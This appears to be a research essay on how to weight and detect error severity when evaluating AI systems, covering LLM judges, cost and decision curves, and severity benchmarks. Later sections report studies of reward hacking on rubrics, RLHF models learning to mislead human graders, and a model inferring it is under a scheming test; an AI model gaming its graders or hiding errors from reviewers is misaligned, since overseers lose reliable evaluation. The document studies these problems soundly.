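A judge can't grade the severity of an error it has missed. Fox and colleagues tested whether judges notice errors, using pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a single planted error. They tried eight simple judge designs and recorded how often each gave the flawed note a lower score than the complete one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The rate was 79% to 94% when the error added or altered something, and 50% to 63% when it left something out. More severe omissions were only a little easier to detect, with the best design reaching 68% on those graded critical and 57% on those graded peripheral.

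Because an omission leaves nothing in the note to check, the researchers used a procedure that lists the facts in the consultation, grades how important each one is, and then checks whether each appears in the note. This gave better results.

This procedure needed severity grades because a consultation yielded about 38 facts, so one missing fact barely changed the share that a note covered. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. When Fox and colleagues flagged notes with low coverage, they caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. When they flagged any note that lacked a critical fact, they caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same checks. In a larger test, also flagging notes that lacked a "supporting" fact raised detection to 59.0%, but 35.7% of the complete notes were flagged too.

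Rough severity grades can therefore be useful even if a clinician would lower some of them. Producing them accounted for 71% of the 45-cent cost per note, more than any other part. In the larger test, the rule still missed 60% of the critical omissions. On notes from commercial scribes, it flagged 22.4% of those in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong, though some of them may have had real gaps. An overseer who adds up the severity of everything such a judge reports will get a total that is too low if the judge misses many severe omissions, or too high if many of the reported omissions are false alarms.

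### Showing a person the model's reasoning

A model could also help a person judge severity instead of replacing them. Fox and colleagues have a little evidence on this. In a second session, the same clinician graded 24 details, of which a model had called 15 critical. Without seeing the model's grades, the clinician called only three of those 15 critical. The clinician then reviewed every disagreement, this time seeing the model's grade and reasoning, and changed five more to critical, for a total of eight.

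One of the five was a patient's cough. The clinician had first graded it peripheral, the lowest level. But the patient also had signs of trouble in the calf, and the two together suggested a blood clot that had traveled to the lungs. In a case like this, the model's explanation gives the grader a link they lacked between a small detail and a serious consequence. The short time spent grading probably mattered too. The clinician had graded all 24 details in under eight minutes, about 20 seconds each, although each came with a full consultation transcript.

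Ten of the 15 disagreements remained after the clinician read the explanations, including two about normal pulse examinations. The clinician reasoned that a missing pulse would be critical to record, while a normal one was closer to supporting, and called it "very borderline".

The session can't show whether the five changes were improvements. The clinician looked again only at the disagreements, so agreement with the model could rise but not fall. A persuasive explanation of a wrong grade might also have changed the clinician's mind, much as participants in Bowman and colleagues' study sometimes believed false claims that their assistant made confidently.

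A sandwiching experiment could test whether a model's explanations help non-experts judge severity or only persuade them. Non-experts would grade the severity of errors on their own, then again after reading a model's explanation. Some explanations would support the specialists' grade, and others would support a different grade just as fluently. If the non-experts moved towards the specialists' grade when the explanation supported it, and didn't change their grade when the explanation supported a different one, the explanations would be helping. If they moved equally far towards whichever grade the explanation supported, the overseer would do no better than by copying the model's grade.

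Another version would use debate, with one model arguing that an error is severe and another that it is mild. This seems most promising when the dispute depends on a fact the overseer can look up, such as whether the patient mentioned an allergy. It is less promising when the dispute is only about values, such as how many hospital stays are as bad as a death.

### Severity scores in automated audits

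In some automated audits, a judge's severity scores also determine what the audit tries next. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) describes such an audit for chatbots that act as mental health counselors. GPT-4o-mini plays a client and tries to draw the chatbot into harmful behavior, such as encouraging dependence or making the client doubt their own experience. The same model, acting as judge, scores the severity of the conversation from 1 to 5 and explains what went wrong. If the score is 1, it uses the explanation to rewrite the client's approach and tries again, for up to five rounds.

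The audit counts any score of 2 or more as a failure of the chatbot. By that standard, 91.4% to 99.7% of attacks succeeded against the eight chatbots tested. Like any error rate, these figures give a conversation that scores 2 the same weight as one that scores 5.

Lee and colleagues report strong agreement between the judge's measurements and human annotators. The success rate depends mainly on whether the judge correctly separates 1s from 2s. An overseer who wants to know how bad the failures are needs to check separately whether specialists would also rank the 4s above the 3s.

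Repeated attempts also magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly gives a score of 2 or more to one harmless conversation in ten, and its mistakes are independent. A harmless chatbot tested in sets of five conversations would then appear to fail at least once in 41% of sets (1 − 0.9⁵).

The search for the worst cases also tends to make the severity scores of the conversations it saves too high, even if the judge is accurate on average. The audit saves the most severe conversation it finds for each of 28 combinations of a type of harm and a role for the chatbot, such as starting the harm or going along with it. It is more likely to save conversations the judge has overrated than ones it has underrated. Checking the judge on randomly chosen conversations would not reveal this problem. An overseer with a limited budget for specialists could instead have them grade the 28 saved conversations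 without seeing the judge's scores.

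## How can models be compared when the costs are unknown?

An overseer who has no reliable severity weights can start by asking which weights would change the decision. Model A made 49 mild errors and one severe error, and model B made 25 and five. If a severe error is s times as bad as a mild one, the two models cost the same when

49 + s = 25 + 5s

The solution is s = 6, the break-even weight. Model A is better if s is higher than this, and B is better if it is lower. The overseer therefore only needs to judge whether a severe error is worse than six mild ones, not whether it is 50 or 5,000 times as bad as one. Whenever each model makes fewer errors in one of the two tiers, the break-even weight is the difference in mild errors divided by the difference in severe errors, here 24/4.

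Published weights fall on both sides of 6, so the choice of model depends on which one is used. With the weight of 5 that Freitag and colleagues gave a major translation error, the weighted errors total 54 for A and 50 for B, so B is better. With NOHARM's weight of 24 or FungiCLEF's 100, A is clearly better. If one expert considers a severe error as bad as 10 mild ones and another considers it as bad as 1,000, both would choose A even though their weights differ by a factor of 100.

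### When one model is better under any weights

With three severity tiers there are two unknown ratios, but sometimes neither matters. Let the weights be w₁ for mild, w₂ for moderate and w₃ for severe errors, each at least as large as the one before. The total cost is then

cost = w₁ · (all errors) + (w₂ − w₁) · (moderate or severe errors) + (w₃ − w₂) · (severe errors)

A severe error appears in all three counts, and its three contributions add up to w₃. A model has tier dominance over its rival if it does at least as well on all three counts. Because no multiplier is negative, a dominant model can't have a higher total cost, whatever the weights. If the model does worse on even one count, some set of increasing weights gives it the higher total cost.

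The counts are cumulative, covering errors at each tier or worse, so a model can have more errors in one tier and still dominate. Suppose one model makes 20 mild errors, 10 moderate and one severe, and another makes 15, 14 and three. The cumulative counts are 31, 11 and 1 for the first model and 32, 17 and 3 for the second. The first is better under any weights that increase with severity, even though it made more mild errors. Neither A nor B dominates, because A made more errors in total and B made a larger number of severe errors.

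To check for dominance, an overseer needs people who can sort errors into ordered tiers, but nobody has to say how far apart the tiers are. But the check often doesn't show which model is better, and it includes weights of 1.01 and 100 for a severe error on equal terms.

### Minimax regret

Experts may be able to give a range for a weight when they can't give a single number. Suppose they agree that a severe error is between 2 and 20 times as bad as a mild one. The range includes 6, so it doesn't settle the choice between A and B. One way to decide is the minimax regret rule. A model's regret at a given weight is how far its weighted error total exceeds the lowest total of any model, and the rule is to choose the model whose largest regret across the range is smallest.

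| | Cost if s = 2 | Cost if s = 20 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 51 | 69 | 16 |
| Model B | 35 | 125 | 56 |

The rule picks A. With two models and one unknown weight, it amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range, here 11, with the break-even weight. The top of the range therefore strongly affects the choice, and it is often the figure experts are least sure of. If they had said 2 to 8, the midpoint would have been 5 and the rule would have picked B.

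The rule's choice also depends on the unit of regret. The table uses mild errors. If we use severe errors instead, A's regret of 16 becomes 8, because a severe error is worth only two mild ones at that end of the range. B's regret of 56 becomes 2.8, because a severe error is worth 20 mild ones at the other end, and the rule now picks B. The overseer has to decide which kind of error is better understood. If it's clear how bad a mild error is but not a severe one, mild errors are the right unit.

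Adding a model that nobody would choose can also change the result. With a range of 2 to 12 and mild errors as the unit, the largest regrets are 16 for A and 24 for B, so the rule picks A. Now add a model C with nine mild and seven severe errors. C does much better than A at the low end of the range, which raises A's largest regret to 28. B's stays at 24 and C's is 32, so the rule now picks B. An overseer who uses minimax regret should first remove any models that are not real candidates.

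### Cost curves

Instead of picking a range, researchers can plot the result for every cost ratio. The best-known method for two-class problems comes from Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*. It combines the cost ratio with another number that is often unknown, the share of cases that are positive (people who are ill, for example). If p is that share and a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, the horizontal axis is

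x = pc / (pc + 1 − p)

and the height of the curve is

y = miss rate · x + false-alarm rate · (1 − x)

The height of the plot is a model's expected cost as a fraction of the highest possible expected cost, which it would incur by getting every case wrong. For a model that gives fixed yes-or-no answers, the plot is a straight line from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right.

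Suppose screening model P misses 10% of ill people and gives 20% of healthy people a false alarm, while model Q misses 30% and gives 5% a false alarm. Their lines cross at x = 0.43, where the two models perform equally well. If 1% of people are ill, this happens when a miss is about 74 times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% are ill, it happens when a miss is about 7 times as bad. Because x combines the relative severity of a miss with how common the disease is, this break-even point can be used when both are uncertain.

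Drummond and Holte compared two decision trees on Japanese credit applications, one with a single question and one with many. The lines crossed at x = 0.445. In that dataset 44.5% of the applications are positive (approved), so at equal costs the two trees have the same error rate, and an overseer who looked at accuracy would rate them equally good. But the one-question tree is better if refusing a good applicant costs more than approving a bad one, and the larger tree is better if the reverse is true.

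The plot also shows when a model is worse than giving every case the same answer. Drummond and Holte approximately repeated a published experiment on sonar signals that had tested decision trees at cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. With one training method, the trees beat a constant answer only for x between 0.28 and 0.75. The ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 lay outside that range, so comparisons at those ratios were between trees that did no better than a constant answer.

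A difference between two models can be statistically reliable at some cost ratios and not at others, and confidence bands around the difference show at which ratios it is reliable. In one of Drummond and Holte's examples, the difference is reliable only for x above 0.7. They resample the two models' answers to the same cases together, because separate confidence bands for each model can overlap even when the models really differ.

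Cost curves have several limits:

- They handle two classes. With more, the number of unknown costs grows roughly with the square of the number of classes.
- They assume that every miss costs the same, which is false for card fraud, where the loss depends on the amount.
- They show relative cost, so they can't tell an overseer how much harm a model would do in total.

A curve that uses the best threshold at each cost ratio is also too optimistic if researchers choose the thresholds on the test data. Setting the threshold from the costs, as Elkan's rule does, avoids this but depends on how well the model's probabilities are calibrated. When Drummond and Holte set thresholds this way for a naive Bayes model on the sonar data, the model did considerably worse than a constant answer for x below 0.2 or above 0.7.

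The statistician David Hand argued that small gains in the laboratory mean little, because unpredictable conditions of use will outweigh them. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, generally agrees but makes an exception for unknown costs and class proportions, since a cost curve covers every combination of the two. The curve doesn't cover changes within a class, such as a new strain of a disease that is harder to detect.

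### Decision curves and net benefit

Medical researchers more often use decision curves, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. The horizontal axis is the threshold probability t. *Decision curve analysis* defines it as the lowest predicted probability at which a doctor or patient would choose to intervene. A threshold of 10% means accepting nine false alarms to find one more ill person. The vertical axis is net benefit:

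net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n · t/(1 − t)

Suppose P and Q each screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. P finds 90 of them with 1,980 false alarms, and Q finds 70 with 495. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 people:

| Threshold | P | Q | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −14 | 44 | −421 | 0 |

At a threshold of 1%, using P is as good as finding 70 ill people with no false alarms, but at 5% it is worse than treating no one. The ranking of the two models reverses at a threshold of about 1.3%, which corresponds to the earlier break-even ratio of 74.

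Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compare decision curves with Brier curves, which are cost curves where the costs determine the threshold. They prove that at any single threshold, the same model is best on both curves. When results are compared or averaged across thresholds, however, the two methods can favor different models because they hold different quantities fixed. Decision curves plot net benefit, which counts every true positive as 1, while Brier curves keep the sum of the false-positive and false-negative costs constant. The choice of unit for regret raises the same problem.

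Neither assumption holds in general. In prostate cancer screening, for instance, a younger man may have a lower threshold for a biopsy because he has more years of life to gain. Finding his cancer is then worth more than finding an older man's, so a net benefit of 0.02 at one threshold doesn't mean the same as 0.02 at another. Millard and colleagues recommend working out how the costs vary in the setting where people will use the model.

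Thresholds also differ between people in the same clinic. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio behind them as subjective and likely to vary between clinicians and between patients. If one model has the highest net benefit at every threshold a reasonable person might hold, this variation doesn't affect the choice of model. If the best model changes within that range, the hospital has to use different models for different patients or find a way to average across thresholds.

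Both methods also set the threshold as if the model's probabilities were calibrated. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a second curve that shows the net benefit the same model would have with corrected probabilities. A large gap between the curves means recalibrating the model might help more than buying a different one.

### Averaging over costs and the H-measure

Many researchers rank models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC) because it is a single number and can be computed without knowing the costs. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, AUC is equivalent to averaging the model's loss over cost ratios, and that the model's own scores determine how much weight each ratio gets.

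Suppose 10% of people have a disease. One calibrated model gives nearly everyone a probability close to 10%, and another gives most people 1% and a few people 90%. AUC evaluates the first model mostly as if a missed illness were about 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second mostly as if it were 99 times as bad, even though the severity of a missed illness shouldn't depend on which model a hospital is testing.

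Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same spread of cost ratios for every model. It averages the model's expected cost over that spread, using the best threshold for each ratio, and compares the result with the cost of the best constant answer:

H = 1 − (model's average cost) / (average cost of the best constant answer)

A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than a constant answer scores 0. The spread is a Beta distribution over c, the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. Hand's original default has the density 6c(1 − c), which peaks at equal costs. It gives only about 0.03% of the weight to cases where a miss is at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so the ratio FungiCLEF's organizers chose would barely affect the default H-measure. Hand and Anagnostopoulos revised the default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012)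 to account for how common each class is. That suits rare classes better, but the rarity of an illness doesn't show how bad it is to miss.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that AUC corresponds to an expected cost when users fix the share of cases to flag instead of a probability threshold. AUC therefore suits a hospital with a limited number of intensive-care beds, but not a doctor who decides about each patient separately.

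Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that most real decisions are of the second kind, with a threshold that is uncertain but not completely unknown. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two conferences, appearing in more than half of the papers that evaluated two-class models. AUC was the most common at the third, a healthcare conference. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score or a similar measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and it is proportional to expected cost averaged evenly over all values of c.

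An even average over all thresholds includes many that no clinician would accept, so Flores and colleagues average only over a plausible range. They also object that Hand's method requires users to choose the spread of the Beta distribution, which few people could justify, whereas a doctor can often say which thresholds are clearly too low or too high. To calculate the score, they move any prediction outside the range to the nearest end, compute the usual Brier score and subtract a correction that is the same for every model.

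Flores and colleagues use the example of tamoxifen, a drug for preventing breast cancer. Experts have recommended offering it to women whose risk of cancer is above 1.66%, 2% or 3%. These thresholds imply that a missed case is between 32 and 59 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. The researchers trained one model specifically for a threshold of 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was the worst of four models, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. When only thresholds between 1.66% and 3% were counted, however, it had the best score, 18% lower than the others. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers moved the ends of the range moderately.

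This approach requires less knowledge than a full cost matrix, but it has the same weakness as minimax regret, since someone has to choose the ends of the range. Its average has a clear meaning only if the cost of a miss stays the same across the range. Flores and colleagues leave problems with more than two classes to future work.

### Reporting the whole severity distribution

Cost curves and decision curves vary only the relative weight of two kinds of error, so they don't suit free-text answers whose errors range from a misspelled name to an invented court case. For those answers, evaluators can publish the number of errors at or above each grade of severity. Readers can then apply their own weights or check whether one model dominates another, meaning it has no more errors at or above any grade and fewer at or above at least one.

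*ERRORQUAKE* is the largest attempt to compare language models this way. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to the 21 models, all open-weight. He describes a model as having a heavy tail if its slope is low, meaning that its errors thin out slowly as severity rises. Based on human ratings, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points but slopes whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, compared with 31 pairs based on ratings by language-model judges.

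Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which have the same error rate and slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. The slopes suggest that DeepSeek's errors are worse. The counts suggest the opposite. These come from language-model judges' grades on about 4,000 of the questions, converted back from Wang's rates per million:

| Errors graded at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
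| 0.5 (all errors) | about 2,340 | about 2,340 |
| 1.5 | 599 | 831 |
| 2.0 | 277 | 399 |
| 2.5 | 44 | 73 |
| 3.0 | 17 | 17 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek comes very close to dominating Ministral. Almost any reasonable severity weights would make it the better model on these grades, although its tail is supposedly heavier. The slopes mislead because Wang's procedure chooses a separate cutoff for each model and ignores errors below it. It fitted DeepSeek's slope to all errors and Ministral's only to errors graded 2.5 or higher. The formula is

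slope = 0.434 / (average grade − cutoff + 0.25)

where the average covers errors at or above the cutoff. Using the same cutoff for both models gives a different picture:

| Cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.12 |

Ministral has the heavier tail when the tail starts at 0.5, and DeepSeek does when it starts at 2.5. The difference at 2.5 is within sampling error, and it arises because DeepSeek has fewer errors than Ministral at 2.5 and the same number at 3.0. A model's tail can look heavier because the model makes fewer moderate errors, just as its average taxonomic distance per mistake can rise when it stops making mild mistakes.

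Wang fixed several checks in advance and reports the ones that failed. One tested whether the ranking of slopes would hold when grades were merged. Even going from nine grades to seven lowered the correlation with the original ranking to 0.43, below the target of 0.85. Wang concludes that users must keep the full scale. But a human rater in a pilot study reliably distinguished only six of the nine grades, so the ranking depends on distinctions that people have trouble making.

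Another result reversed when the cutoff changed. Among 14 models of the standard "dense" design, larger models had lower slopes (the correlation between size and slope was −0.56). The correlation was +0.84 with a fixed cutoff of 1.5 and +0.79 with a fixed cutoff of 0.5. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small slips and that extreme fabrications are a larger share of their errors.

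The scoring may also be partly responsible. Each answer's score was supposed to be the average of two judges' grades, but the second judge often failed to return a grade for the smaller models' answers. Only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's 4,000 answers had two grades. Averaging pulls extreme grades towards the middle, so errors that only one judge graded can look more severe.

The broader claim that models with similar error rates can differ in severity doesn't depend on slopes. When Wang compared how many errors each model had at 3.0 or higher, 58 pairs with similar error rates differed reliably. At 2.5 or higher, 76 pairs did. These counts are easier to interpret than slopes and require no curve fitting, but they still depend on the judges' grades. A human rater audited 340 answers that the judges had graded 2.0 and considered about a third of the grades much too harsh. That share ranged from 15%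 to 55% across models, so harsh grading could create some of the differences between them.

### Severe errors that a test did not show

A table of counts says little about errors too rare to appear in it. If a model makes a severe error in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If severe errors occur at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A test with no severe errors therefore rules out only rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 cases with no severe errors, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no severe errors.

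When severe errors carry a high weight, unseen ones can matter more than the errors in the results. Suppose a model makes 49 mild errors and no severe ones in 1,000 cases. If a mild error counts as 1, the model's measured cost is 0.049 per case. If a severe error counts as 100, unseen severe errors could add as much as 0.3 per case, about six times the measured cost.

The comparison between A and B is also less certain than the break-even weight suggests, because they made only six severe errors between them. If both had the same true rate, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The difference in mild errors, 49 against 25, is much harder to explain by chance. So the test gives good evidence that B makes fewer mild errors but only weak evidence that A makes fewer severe ones. If a test twice as long found ten severe errors against two, a split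 that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

Eleven of Wang's 21 models had no errors at the top grade of 4.0, so a table of expected errors per million questions lists them at zero. With about 4,000 questions per model, their true rates could be as high as 750 per million. Several other models are listed at about 250 per million because each made a single such error.

Frequent mild errors might help predict rare severe ones, as small earthquakes help seismologists estimate how often large ones occur. Wang tested this by fitting slopes to errors on easy questions and using them to predict the number of errors graded 3.0 or higher on hard questions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual numbers, below the target of 0.75. Only four of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were all too low, so an overseer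 who relied on them would have underestimated the danger.

Rare errors also decided the ranking on poison cost in FungiCLEF 2024. Picek and colleagues report 22,412 test observations, split 80/20 between a public and a private part. The final scores come from the private part, which is therefore about 4,482 observations. Multiplying a team's average cost by that number gives its total cost, and each poisonous mushroom labeled edible adds 100 to the total:

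| Team | Poison cost | Total cost | Most misses possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| upupup | 0.072 | 323 | 3 |
| IES | 0.081 | 363 | 3 |
| jack-etheredge | 0.082 | 368 | 3 |
| chirmy | 0.396 | 1,775 | 17 |

The winning total of 323 could be three misses and 23 false alarms, or no misses and 323 false alarms. The scores can't show which of the top three programs was least likely to poison someone. First and third place are about 45 points apart, less than half the cost of one miss. A single additional miss would have raised upupup's score to 0.094 and dropped the team to third. (If the private part was actually the larger one, the most misses possible for upupup would be 12.)

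For the miss rate, n is the number of poisonous mushrooms, because only those can be missed. If they made up 4.4% of the test images, as they did of the training images, there were about 200. Even a program that missed none of them could have a true miss rate of up to 1.5%, or about one in 67.

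## What happens when the severity judgements are wrong?

Break-even weights, dominance checks and severity counts all start from errors already sorted by severity. If the sorting is wrong, an overseer can pick the worse model and see nothing unusual in the results. Some very large sorting mistakes don't affect the choice, though, while some smaller ones reverse it.

### Severe errors that pass for mild ones

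With weights of 1 for a mild error and 100 for a severe one, model A (49 mild errors and one severe) has a weighted error total of 149, and model B (25 mild and five severe) has 525. If an overseer mistakes the same share m of each model's severe errors for mild ones, a severe error counts as 100 − 99m on average. A ranks better than B as long as this average stays above the break-even weight of 6, so the ranking reverses only if the overseer misjudges more than 94/99 of the severe errors, or about 95%.

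Mistakes that affect the two models unequally do far more damage. If the overseer recognizes A's severe error but only one of B's five, B seems to have 29 mild errors and one severe one. That gives B a weighted total of 129, which makes it look better than A. This overseer recognized a third of all the severe errors, but one who recognized only a tenth of each model's severe errors would on average have chosen correctly.

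Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives a formula for what happens when a language-model judge compares the success rates of an old and a new version of an AI agent:

apparent difference = J · (true difference) + δ

J is the share of real successes that the judge accepts minus the share of failures it accepts, and δ is the effect of any change in those shares between the versions. If the shares stay the same, δ is zero, and a judge that does better than chance can only make the difference look smaller. If they change, δ can outweigh a small difference and make the worse version look better. Li ran three judges on 20 pairs of coding-agent versions and found a detectable δ in 32 of the 60 comparisons. The judges also accepted failed code fixes more often when the agent was more capable. They were judging whether a fix worked, not how bad a failure would be, but if severity judges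 erred in the same way, they would hide the worst errors of the strongest models.

Recognition also depends on the type of error. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a model's written reasoning about moral questions and showed each of 800 people one example. People flagged 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations that had no error. If an overseer recognized severe errors at these rates, a model whose severe errors were all omissions could make 1.7 times as many severe errors as a model whose severe errors were all invented details, and the two would seem equally safe. That difference is too small to reverse the ranking of A and B, but large enough to reverse many closer comparisons.

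Mistaking mild errors for severe ones reverses the ranking at a much lower rate than failing to recognise severe ones does. If the overseer judges 16% of the mild errors in both models to be severe, A's apparent cost rises to about 925 and B's to about 921, because A has nearly twice as many mild errors. The formula's δ isn't zero here, because the same rate per error produces more misjudgements per case in A. Strict judges, which the models in the AI-scribe study may have been, are therefore not necessarily the safe choice.

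### A wrong cost ratio

An overseer's estimate of how much worse one error is than another can also change what a model tells each user. Suppose a mushroom has a 5% chance of being poisonous, and a needless warning counts as 1 unit of harm. If calling a poisonous mushroom edible is 1,000 times as bad, the answer "edible" has an expected harm of 50 and "poisonous" has 0.95. An overseer who believes the ratio is 10 has the model warn only when the chance of poison is above 1 in 11, so the model answers "edible" and adds about 49 to the expected harm. If the true ratio is 10 and the overseer believes it is 1,000, the model answers "poisonous", which raises the expected harm by only 0.45, from 0.5 to 0.95.

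An overseer who is unsure of the ratio should therefore lean towards warning. Expected loss rises in proportion to the ratio, so the overseer should use the average of the possible ratios, weighted by their probabilities. If the ratio has a 99% chance of being 10 and a 1% chance of being 1,000, the average is 19.9, which is just enough to justify a warning at 5%.

But the asymmetry disappears for mushrooms that are very probably safe. Both mistakes change the answer for mushrooms whose chance of being poisonous is between 1 in 1,001 and 1 in 11. At a chance of 0.2%, each mistake adds about 1 to the expected harm. At 0.15%, overestimating the ratio adds 0.98 and underestimating it adds 0.50. If a forager finds about a hundred mushrooms at 0.15% for every one at 5%, the two mistakes do equal harm overall. If the forager finds more than a hundred, overestimating does more harm because it leads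 to needless warnings.

Needless warnings can also make people ignore the necessary ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 mushrooms are poisonous, but only five of the poisonous ones are among the 10 that look suspicious. A program that warns only about the suspicious mushrooms misses five poisonous ones. If a program instead warns about all 1,000 and people ignore more than half of its warnings, they will eat more than five poisonous mushrooms.

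### Harms missing from the scale

A harm that the scale leaves out has a weight of zero, and adjusting the other weights doesn't change that. SnakeCLEF's assumptions left out allergic reactions to antivenom, for example. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so a medical scale that covered only false statements would have missed them. Harm to third parties is easy to leave out because the test case describes only the patient.

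Once someone has named a missing harm, an overseer can work out how bad it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose model A needlessly sends 40 more people to an emergency department than model B does, and the scale ignores the delay to other patients. A leads B by the equivalent of 376 mild errors, so the choice changes only if each needless visit harms other patients more than 9.4 mild errors would. A doctor may be able to judge whether it does without putting a number on the harm. The method does not help with harms that nobody has thought of.

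Leaving out a harm may be worse than giving it the wrong weight. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained AI agents in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. They trained the agents on nine deliberately faulty scores and checked the results against the intended one. Larger models did worse by the intended score with only one of the four faulty scores that measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and with four of the five that used a wrong or incomplete measure. In the epidemic simulation, for example, the faulty score included harm to health and the economy but left out political harm. The larger model imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection, which kept both included harms low but might have caused public unrest.

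Nine scores are a small sample, and the results depend on how wrong the researchers made each one. One of the wrongly weighted scores that looked harmless made the agent worse when training continued longer.

### Training on the score

Wrong weights become more dangerous when developers train a model on the score. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the score counts a severe error as 5 mild ones when it is really as bad as 100. Any change that removes more than 5 but fewer than 100 mild errors for each severe error it adds will then improve the score and increase the harm. For example, removing 20 mild errors and adding one severe one improves the score by 15 but increases the harm by the equivalent of 80 mild errors. An overseer comparing two finished models might never encounter such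 a change, but training pushes the model towards them because they improve the score.

Several experiments from 2026 show a related failure with rubrics of weighted criteria, like HealthBench's. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) reports that in one large collection of rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something and only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of something undesirable. After training on medical questions, a small open model met 42.5% of the first kind of criterion, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Its answers became more complete but less accurate. Leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

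The obvious fix, raising the weights on the criteria that penalize bad content, helped only slightly in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used the same medical data. A judge working without a rubric preferred the resulting model to the untrained one 8.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% after ordinary rubric training. Training that instead added a measure of how many sentences in the answer were both necessary and correct raised the figure to 68.0%. The new measure covered faults that no criterion had listed, which higher weights could not do.

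*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the problem to scoring answers by adding up points. If a rubric gives 10 points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and 3 for each of several routine tips, an answer that leaves out the ambulance advice and adds four tips gains 2 points. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by 0.9 points, no more than the change from harmless rewording. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points.

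The training results were consistent with these figures. The model's score on its own kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Changing the rubric's weights left the physician-criteria score at 25.3. Grouping the rubric's criteria, so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting all of them, raised it to 34.9, and having the grader score the whole list at once raised it to 36.7. Both are still far below the untrained model's 54.1. NOHARM's formula already prevents an answer from making up for severe errors with points earned elsewhere.

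These three studies used small open models and mostly language-model judges, and drew their rubrics from the same collection. The effect also varies by subject. In the third study, training on writing rubrics improved the model on the separate criteria too.

Training can also push errors towards whatever the grader fails to notice. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical tasks and checked the criteria that a weak grader newly credited as training went on. The share of these that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Human graders have the same weakness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that after a model was trained on human feedback, people's error rate in judging its answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on reading questions and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming.

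In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that when AI agents do research on AI safety, the mistakes that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, because human approval shapes the agents' work. They expect this even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a model makes 10 mild errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 10 severe ones, which they catch 20% of the time, and training removes those same percentages of each kind. One mild error and eight severe ones remain. The number of errors that reviewers catch falls from 11 to 2.5, a drop of 77%, but if a severe error counts 100 times as much as a mild one, the total severity of the model's errors falls by only 21%.

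Some of these mistakes may also look trivial because no person would make them. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent testing whether a model is scheming names the file "scheming_test.py". A reviewer might see only a clumsy file name, but the model can learn from it that it is being tested, which could invalidate the result.

### How far weights can move a score

Defenders of severity weighting can reply that moderate mistakes in the weights often leave rankings unchanged. A, for example, stays ahead of B at any weight above 6. More generally, if every weight is within a factor of k of the truth, each model's total is too, and the ratio between two totals is wrong by at most a factor of k². B's true total is 3.52 times A's, so the ranking is safe if every weight is within a factor of 1.88 of the truth. This bound doesn't cover errors placed in the wrong tier or harms left out,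 since a weight of zero is wrong by more than any factor.

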